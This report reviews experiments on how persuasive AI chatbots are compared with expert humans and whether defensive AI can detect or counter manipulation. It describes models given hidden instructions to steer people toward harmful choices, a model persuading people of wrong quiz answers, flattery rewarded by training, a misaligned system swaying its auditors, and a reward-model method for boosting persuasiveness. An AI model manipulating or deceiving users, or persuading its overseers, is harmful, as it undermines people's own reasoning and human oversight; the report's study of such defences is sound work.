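# Can AI protect people from AI persuasion?

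## What do persuasion, manipulation and defence mean here?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. It happens mostly in written conversation with chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They found in experiments that AI systems now persuade better than expert humans in written conversation.

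One proposed defence against AI persuasion is to give people an AI system of their own. In this report, the persuader is the AI system that tries to change a person's mind. The defender is an AI system that works for that person by detecting manipulation, warning of it, filtering it out or arguing back. The detector is the part of the defender that judges whether a message is manipulative. Critics argue that a defender must be as capable as the persuader it defends against, which this report calls the parity claim. If they are right, building a good defender more or less means building a good manipulator too.

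### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether the means are fair or unfair. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. In their review of research on persuasive language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) prefer the broader sense, partly because a chatbot instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both fair and unfair means.

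Rational persuasion is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses nearly the same test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also requires that the persuader's goals be transparent and that the person have room to reflect.

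Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. This definition deliberately lists several tactics, because simpler definitions leave some out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples to each of them. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone. Defining it as trickery covers Shakespeare's Iago but excludes nagging and emotional blackmail. Pressure covers both of those but not the person who quietly misdirects. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, but according to the encyclopedia, such a definition doesn't explain what these tactics have in common. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a philosophical book on manipulation, suggests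 that no definition may ever capture it. This matters less to a defender than to philosophers, because a defender has to deal with both lies and guilt trips whether or not they share an essence.

The experiments often define manipulation more narrowly than this report does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) counts only covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. This report's definition also covers a chatbot that announces its aim and then uses guilt to wear the user down.

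Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation always does because it gets around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A defender that acts during a conversation has to judge the process, because the outcome isn't known yet.

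### When every sentence is true

Suppose a woman buying a washing machine asks an AI shopping assistant, "Is the £90 five-year warranty worth it?" The assistant replies, "A new drum costs £300 to fit, and the warranty covers it in full." She asks, "Do they break often?" It answers, "The drum is the most common repair on this model." She buys the warranty.

Everything the assistant told her is true, but it left out that only one machine in twenty needs a new drum within five years and that other repairs are rare and cheap. The cover is therefore worth little more than £15 to the average buyer. (The figures are invented.) The assistant's second answer is also true, but it doesn't answer what she asked.

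Whether this is manipulation seems to depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. She could check each claim and reject it, which looks like rational persuasion, but she could not inspect how the claims were selected. If the shop pays for the assistant and presents it as neutral advice, the aim is hidden and the exchange is manipulative. If a banner above the chat reads "sales assistant", this is ordinary selling, though perhaps slightly unscrupulous. If the system simply learned its habits from marketing pages in its training text, it is hard to identify any aim. The words are identical in all three cases, so a detector that reads only the transcript cannot distinguish them.

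Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Asking for complete answers would not help much, since every answer leaves something out. Surgeons face a similar problem when they describe risk, because they have to put one number first. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality rate. The encyclopedia argues that unavoidable slant does not excuse deliberate slant, against writers who conclude that choosing the frame on purpose is harmless. It compares this to a man on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people, and who uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. But because some slant is unavoidable, deliberate slant is very hard to spot from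 outside.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did much to popularise the phrase "superhuman persuasion". On 25 October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman did not say in the post what would count as superhuman, and the word could mean at least three things.

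The weakest standard is "better than ordinary people". Researchers test this by comparing AI with members of the public who are paid to persuade strangers online. The standard is easy to meet because most people have had little practice at persuading strangers.

In this report, "superhuman persuasion" has a stronger meaning, which is persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, so their evidence applies directly to this meaning, at least for text.

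The strongest is "impossible to resist", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published two months after Altman's post, came close to it. The framework graded the persuasive power of OpenAI's models on four levels. "Medium" was roughly the effect of a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" was the effect of someone able to change the direction of a whole country. "Critical", the only level it called "superhuman", was the power to get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, to some criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's reason, that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and finds it unconvincing.

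No experiment comes near showing irresistible persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. That is a lot for one conversation, but more than half still didn't support the policy. Simon also doubts that such systems will become all-powerful outside the laboratory, because they have to get someone's attention before they can persuade them.

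Which defences are worthwhile depends on how strong the persuader is. A warning is useless against a persuader that nobody can resist, and a defender strong enough to overrule that persuader would be about as alarming. But if the persuader is merely better than a champion debater, a defence that removes half the effect is worth having.

### Where the threat comes from

A person can misuse AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes malicious actors who manipulate people into harmful decisions, and political actors who may use AI to spread extremist views. Fraud and propaganda are not new, but AI makes them cheaper because a language model can hold many conversations at once, which used to require staff.

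A company can deploy an assistant with a hidden commercial aim, as in one version of the washing-machine story. Jones and Bergen raised the possibility that advertising would fund chatbots as it funds search engines, and that the highest bidder would control their biases. Developers have written rules against the worst of this. Anthropic allows businesses to restrict what its assistant Claude discusses but not to turn it against users' basic interests, and it forbids techniques such as false urgency and the exploitation of emotions. OpenAI likewise wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. These are statements of intent, and they leave a wide grey area. Anthropic's example of an acceptable restriction is an airline that instructs its assistant not to discuss the weather even when a customer asks. The motive is probably innocent,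 since the airline does not want to appear to predict delays, but the customer still goes without a relevant fact.

Finally, an AI system might pursue an aim that its training produced and nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the case of a misaligned system that wins over the people whose job is to audit it. Milder versions don't require scheming. Training that rewards a model for answers people like can also reward flattery, as Smith and colleagues note, and flattery reinforces what people already think. Altman seems to have moved towards this kind of worry. According to the summary of his podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he is more concerned about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover.

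For a defender, these cases differ in whether anybody knows the aim. A scammer knows it and will not tell. A company has probably written it down somewhere, so a law could force the company to disclose it. A misaligned system's aim may not be written down anywhere, and a defender would have to infer it from the system's behaviour. The experiments model the scammer and the company better than they model the misaligned system. Smith et al. and Akbulut et al., for example, both gave a model its hidden goal in written instructions.

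### What a defender can do

A defender can do four jobs, and they make very different demands on it.

AI can give people a general warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that developers and others can instruct chatbots to persuade, so the information chatbots give may be biased or selective. In one of its two studies, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue. The general notice is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on understanding the conversation. The parity claim barely applies to this kind of warning, because a printed card could provide it.

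AI can flag particular messages. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that puts a tag under a suspect message. Users who open the tag see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or a false appeal to scarcity), an explanation of how it might work on them, and the hidden incentive it may serve. An early version also kept a running panel of everything detected so far, but the researchers removed the panel because the twelve people who tried it found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it. Flagging depends entirely on the detector, and a detector that spots manipulative language may still fail to predict its effect on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that none of four earlier automated methods reliably predicted how far people's beliefs shifted.

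A defender can also argue the other side. For the woman with the washing machine, this would mean giving her the one-in-twenty figure. Arguing the other side takes knowledge of the subject and some skill at persuasion, so the parity claim becomes relevant here. The defender's task is easier if it can use truth-favouring techniques, which work much better for true claims than for false ones. Pointing someone to a repair record they can check for themselves may be one such technique.

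A defensive AI can also filter messages, blocking or rewriting them before they reach the person, much as a spam filter does with email. Filtering requires the least effort from users and gives the defender the most power, because users who never saw a message can't dispute its removal the way they could dispute a tag or an argument.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talk to the persuader. Because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice and may shift a little just from thinking about the question, researchers randomly assign some people to a neutral conversation instead. They then subtract the change in this group from the change in the group that talked to the persuader. The difference is called the percentage-point shift.

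With invented numbers:

| Group | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 40 | 41 | 1 | none, by definition |
| Persuader, no warning | 40 | 52 | 12 | 11 |
| Persuader, with warning | 40 | 46 | 6 | 5 |

The persuader's effect is 11 points, and the warning cuts it to 5, a reduction of about 55%. If we didn't subtract the neutral group's 1-point drift, we would compare 12 with 6 and report 50%. The error is small here, but it grows with the drift.

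Real studies use different comparison groups, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly. Hackenburg and colleagues used the neutral chat as their comparison. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the effects show how much more a conversation persuades people than reading the cards does. Smith and colleagues report that DISARM reduced belief shift by 78% in a comparison where both groups had talked to the manipulative chatbot. In the study closest to the invented example, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the average shift fell from about 13 points to 6.3 when people learned that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them.

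A study without a neutral group can still measure how well a defence works. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention*, the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting position. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, so some of the movement towards the chatbot's side would have happened anyway. This inflates any estimate of how persuasive the chatbot was. But it affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the difference between the two groups is still a fair estimate of the warning's effect.

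An average also doesn't show how the effect was spread across people. An effect of 11 points could mean that everyone shifted by 11, or that one person in five shifted by 55 and the rest did not change. The second would be far more worrying if that one person in five were unusually vulnerable. The scale doesn't measure whether a shift was for the better, either. A defender that taught people to ignore every chatbot would achieve a 100% reduction in persuasion, including persuasion by chatbots that were right.

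The most awkward limitation of measuring agreement is that it doesn't show what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the effects of different persuasion strategies on people's attitudes and on behaviour such as signing a petition, and found no correlation between the two. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by also asking participants to commit money after the conversation. Most studies of defences measure only agreement, and a defence that halves the shift in agreement may have a larger or smaller effect on behaviour.

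## How persuasive is AI now, and why?

Until recently, most research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first covered 121 randomised trials and concluded in December 2023 that AI was as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour. The second covered eight studies and found no significant overall difference. Bocconi University describes a March 2025 experiment that tested single messages from 24 models. The researchers concluded that larger models alone would probably not bring about the feared "superhuman persuasion".

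But AI can be more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI conversations to 200-word messages written by the same models. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for one OpenAI model and 52% more persuasive for another.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments with expert humans between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants talked by text with a human or an AI that argued for one of ten British policy proposals. Participants did not know which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured how many percentage points participants'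 agreement with the proposal shifted. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

The researchers recruited both ordinary people and skilled persuaders as human opponents. The ordinary people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find more persuasive people, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each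 expert group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Averages like these could hide a few very persuasive humans, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each individual persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points. Of the participants who started out against a proposal, 24–34% supported it after talking to a human, depending on the group, compared with 48% after talking to the AI. The AI's lead over humans was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

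Board-game players have improved by studying AI systems that beat them, so in the second experiment the researchers tried the same thing with 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw which of their own conversations had worked. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before the coaching. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI's results in the same experiment, where the AI did better than its average.)

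### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment added a constrained AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater.

Making the models wait was easy, but they followed length instructions only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters'. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next target would be 48, to bring its final average to the debaters' 54.

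Under these conditions the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much, and they found it more human than before.

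The researchers think the number of checkable claims explains this. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

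This is good evidence but not conclusive, because thirteen group averages are a small sample and the constraint changed length, speed and number of claims all at once. The coaching figures also imply that the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation even after coaching, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Humans may therefore persuade more with each claim than AI does, or they may persuade people in other ways too. The researchers also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

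Whatever the reason, a defender against this kind of persuader has to deal mostly with a large volume of claims, more than with secret psychological tricks. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a person reads two or three checkable statements a minute and can't look them up while keeping the conversation going. Software can look them up during the conversation. The researchers' program extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them by searching the web, although only after the conversation had ended.

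Slowing the AI down cut the number of claims it made by about two-thirds but cut its persuasive effect by only about 30%, leaving it as persuasive as a coached champion debater. This suggests that capping length and speed as a policy would make AI less persuasive but not harmless.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers chose their information-heavy instructions because of an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from tiny ones to the best available in May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information the models had about the person.

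Model size made only a modest difference to persuasiveness. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and among commercial models the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the roughly 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. The difference between the two versions must come from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to produce text.

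The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In one attempt, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this barely increased persuasiveness. The other attempt used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They trained it on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

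This raised the effect of a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Since Llama is free to download, a propagandist could do something similar without any AI company's permission, and safeguards at the big companies would not prevent it.

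Instructions also made a difference. The models had an effect of 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some strategies that sound more sophisticated did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which uses open questions and personal stories.

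Personalisation, perhaps the most famous worry about political persuasion, added just 0.4 points on average. This is only partly reassuring, because the models knew just a participant's opinion on the issue, the reasons for it, and at most nine other facts such as age and party. An assistant that has talked to somebody every day for a year would know much more, and the experiment didn't test how useful that would be.

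### More persuasive and less accurate

Persuading people by giving them information would be fairly benign if the information were reliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version's share was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

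The evidence suggests that models' errors are a by-product of making many claims and don't themselves make the models more persuasive. One model made more false claims when told to use made-up information, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the experimental conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims but fewer false ones.

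False claims don't seem to put people off, however. In the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up". Participants were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot when given false claims as when given true ones.

A fact-checking defender would therefore give people something they lack, but it would leave much of the persuasion in place. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in the *Levers* experiments, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30% were false. If a defender removed every false claim, about 15 would remain, all supporting the same side. This is the washing-machine problem on a larger scale, and to correct it the defender would have to notice what the persuader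 left out.

### Deception and hidden aims

Political opinions have no answer key, so it is hard to say whether someone who changed their mind was right to. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Participants earned money for choosing the right one of two answers while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), argued with them in a chat window. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

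| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people. It raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, so the larger drop doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to argue for. But in one short exchange, the fact that an answer was wrong did little to stop Claude from persuading people of it.

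People got better at resisting Claude over several exchanges. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders at getting people to choose its answer, and that lead shrank by about one point with every question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Confidently rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made no difference to how often people followed that persuader's later advice. This is encouraging for defence, but it depends on people already knowing some of the answers, as they did with the easy quiz questions and may not in a conversation about pensions.

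A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 gave weaker results. DeepSeek was no better than the humans at persuasion overall, although it was better at deceiving people. The follow-up had no new human persuaders, so it reused the human results from the first experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The two research groups disagree about why AI is persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage was partly associated with its use of words such as "completely" and "totally", which suggests that people respond to confidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, the AI used fewer such words, and adjusting for this did not reduce its lead. They may both be right, because confidence could well matter more in a quiz, where people want to know the correct answer, than in an argument about tax. I put more weight on the number of claims, mainly because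 Hackenburg and colleagues tested it by changing the AI's output directly, while the evidence on confident wording is only a correlation.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants with hidden aims in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to choose between four options, one good and three harmful, in imaginary situations such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Participants then discussed the choice with an assistant based on GPT-4o. One group had a neutral assistant, and a second had one with secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option. The third group's assistant had these instructions and a list of established manipulation tactics.

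In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another, both far below 60%.

Giving the assistant the list of tactics barely changed what people chose, though it may have shifted their ratings of the financial options somewhat further. It also seems to have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of the people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful.

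In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o didn't need anyone to teach it specific manipulation tactics. A defender that looks only for well-known tricks could therefore miss a good deal, especially since nobody in the experiment had real money at stake and real persuaders would have more reason to be careful. The paper's conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm goes a little too far, because even the assistant without the list of tactics knew the participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that came with them.

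### People argue back less

Persuasion also depends on what the person does during the conversation. In a series of studies reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's original view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

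The reason seems to be that people see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it could not truly hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. When two people disagree, each usually tries to persuade the other, which means rehearsing the arguments for their own side. People put much less effort into this when they have no hope of winning.

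Participants in the contest with the debaters did not know when their partner was an AI, so Tomaino's effect can't explain the AI's lead. The effect might make the lead larger in ordinary life, where people usually know they are talking to a chatbot. Telling people "this is an AI" therefore seems a poor defence by itself. A defender might do better to encourage people to object, or to raise the objections for them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may also leave people less opportunity to argue back.

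### Outside the laboratory

All these experiments are somewhat artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their own. Their participants had signed up for paid studies, and the persuaders were strangers to them. People may respond differently to someone they know and trust. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers, and humans might do better face to face. The platform also put the human persuaders at some disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

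Simon's objection about attention is more general. He argues that persuading people who have already sat down to talk is the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Campaigns would want that saving of about a quarter to a half, but it is much smaller than one might expect given that an AI conversation costs almost nothing.

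Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree with him on this point. They note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and accept that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a political conversation without paying them.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI can also change what people do. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

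In this experiment, the AI was instead told to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, since earlier research had found this effective at changing behaviour. Participants rated it above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, with the biggest differences in helping people plan how to act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. People who felt convinced may simply have given high marks for everything. Still, the ratings are a reason not to assume that the number of claims an AI makes explains its success in winning donations as well as it explains its success in changing opinions. A defender that protects people's money may have to watch for pressure as well as check facts.

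I don't think the donation result refutes Simon. The researchers paid people to be in the conversation, so the experiment didn't test the part he considers difficult. A street fundraiser, for example, has to get people to stop first. The money was also an unexpected £1 from the researchers, and giving part of it away is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or setting up a monthly donation.

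But Simon's objection applies much more to some persuaders than to others. A political campaign or a scammer has to find people and hold their interest. The company behind a popular chatbot already has people's attention because they come to it with questions, as does a shop with an AI assistant or a misaligned system whose users rely on it for advice. These persuaders mostly don't have to win attention first, so the laboratory results are a better guide to what they could do.

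How much AI's persuasiveness matters also depends on how long the effects last. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to AI and to expert humans, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either AI or humans.

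The drop to 1.9 points is steep, though it is perhaps surprising that any effect lasted after a single conversation. A persuader with only one chance would probably achieve little that lasts. But an assistant that people use every day can raise the subject again and again, and researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, strengthen it, or lead people to ignore the assistant.

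## Why might AI defenders level the field?

In the experiments that measured AI's persuasiveness, people faced the persuader alone. They couldn't look up 37 claims in 14 minutes, and nobody was there to point out what the persuader had left out. Supporters of AI defenders think this needn't be true of ordinary life. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could have an AI as capable as the persuader's.
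2. Spotting a trick is easier than inventing one.
3. The defender can see the whole conversation and has time to check it.
4. So the persuader's advantage shrinks.

The first three premises are empirical. Premise 1 depends on who can get the best models and who will pay to run them. Premise 2 holds for sudoku, where checking a finished puzzle is easier than solving one, but sudoku has rules that settle whether a solution is right, and manipulation may have nothing similar. Premise 3 is partly true by design, since software can check a long reply in the minute or so that a person takes to read it. But even if the washing-machine buyer's defender checked every word of her conversation, that might not reveal who paid for the shopping assistant.

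The conclusion also requires that people notice the defender's advice and follow it when it is right, a premise missing from the list. The conclusion is modest, though, because it doesn't require the defender to win every time.

Premises 1 and 2 can partly substitute for each other. If spotting tricks is much easier than inventing them, a cheap and fairly weak defender is enough. If spotting them is just as hard, the defender has to be as capable as the persuader, and the argument depends on premise 1.

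### Training a persuader in order to build a detector

*Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2022) proposes a way to give the defender a head start. Its author was mainly worried about the people who train AI systems. Developers reward a model when human raters approve of its answers, so if a model can manipulate the raters, training will reward manipulation. The proposal is to have AI find the tricks first, in a secure test environment:

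1. Developers train a persuader to convince people of statements whose truth the developers already know, some true and some false. It may manipulate people if that works.
2. A second model, the analyser, reads the conversations and describes the techniques clearly enough for a person to check whether a text contains them.
3. Developers train a detector to recognise those techniques, and people check a random sample of its work.
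4. The persuader tries again on people who now have the detector's help, so it has to find new techniques. The cycle repeats until it stops finding any.

The techniques could be as simple as an appeal to emotion or as subtle as using "important" in slightly different senses at two points in an argument. The easy version of the experiment would use people recruited online and statements about science or history. The author prefers a harder version that uses the people who actually supervise AI systems and statements from their own work, such as why a model wrote a piece of code a particular way. Ideally, they wouldn't know when to expect deception. The harder version would reveal tricks that work only in that setting, but it would take up a lot of expensive time.

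Developers would then release the detector and keep the persuader private. Since the models they release aren't trained to manipulate people, the detector should recognize tricks that those models haven't learned. A released model might still come up with a trick during a conversation, but the detector has probably encountered it already, unless the model happens on one that the persuader missed in a deliberate search. Developers would repeat the process for each new generation of models.

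This head start helps only against the developer's own models. A propagandist can also train a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one from a small model that anyone can download. The detector has an advantage against a propagandist's persuader only if both sides happen to discover the same tricks.

The detector's warnings would also need careful wording. In the author's example, a detector tells the user that an explanation has features three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. About half the claims in training are false, so a claim with this warning has a 75% chance of being false. But Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their *Levers* experiments accurate. If the detector gave the same warning about claims like those, only about 41% of the claims it flagged would be false.

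Random checks can also miss rare mistakes. If the detector makes a certain mistake once in every hundred outputs, a check of 100 outputs has about a 63% chance of finding it. If the mistake occurs once in a thousand outputs, the chance is below 10%. The author similarly argues that sampling would probably miss rare, high-stakes lies.

### Would honest persuaders use better arguments?

The author also expects the training cycle to change how persuaders argue. Suppose a persuader can either flatter someone or point to a repair record that the person can check. Flattery works about equally well for true and false claims. Pointing to the record is a truth-favouring technique, because the record would expose a false claim.

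The detector learns that checkable records tend to accompany true claims, and it tells the person so. Pointing to a record now works better, and flattery works worse. A persuader with a true claim will therefore point to the record. One with a false claim can't, so it will offer something that looks like a checkable record. From then on, according to the paper, the persuader's ability to fake good arguments competes with the detector's ability to spot the fakes.

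The persuader probably won't hold back good techniques in honest conversations just to keep the detector from learning to expect them. Training rewards each conversation separately, so the persuader gains nothing by doing badly in one conversation to make a later lie easier.

This is a reasonable argument, but nearly everything depends on who wins the race. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a persuader with a true claim always points to a record. The value of seeing a record then depends on how often persuaders with false claims can produce a convincing fake:

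| False claims with a convincing fake record | Chance that a claim with an apparent record is true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

In the last case, people learn almost nothing from an apparent record. The detector would stop treating it as a good sign, and honest persuaders would lose their reason to prefer it. So the author's prediction holds only while the detector is ahead of the persuader. Each round of training also gives the persuader practice at faking.

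People without a defender seem likely to lose this race. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude was about as good at arguing for wrong answers as for right ones. Participants in the contest with expert humans felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones, so giving people a lot of facts doesn't seem to favour the truth. Pointing to evidence favours the truth only if somebody looks at the evidence. People rarely do this mid-conversation, but a defender could. Perhaps the best reason to like the proposal is that, by checking sources, a defender could turn an ordinary technique into a truth-favouring one.

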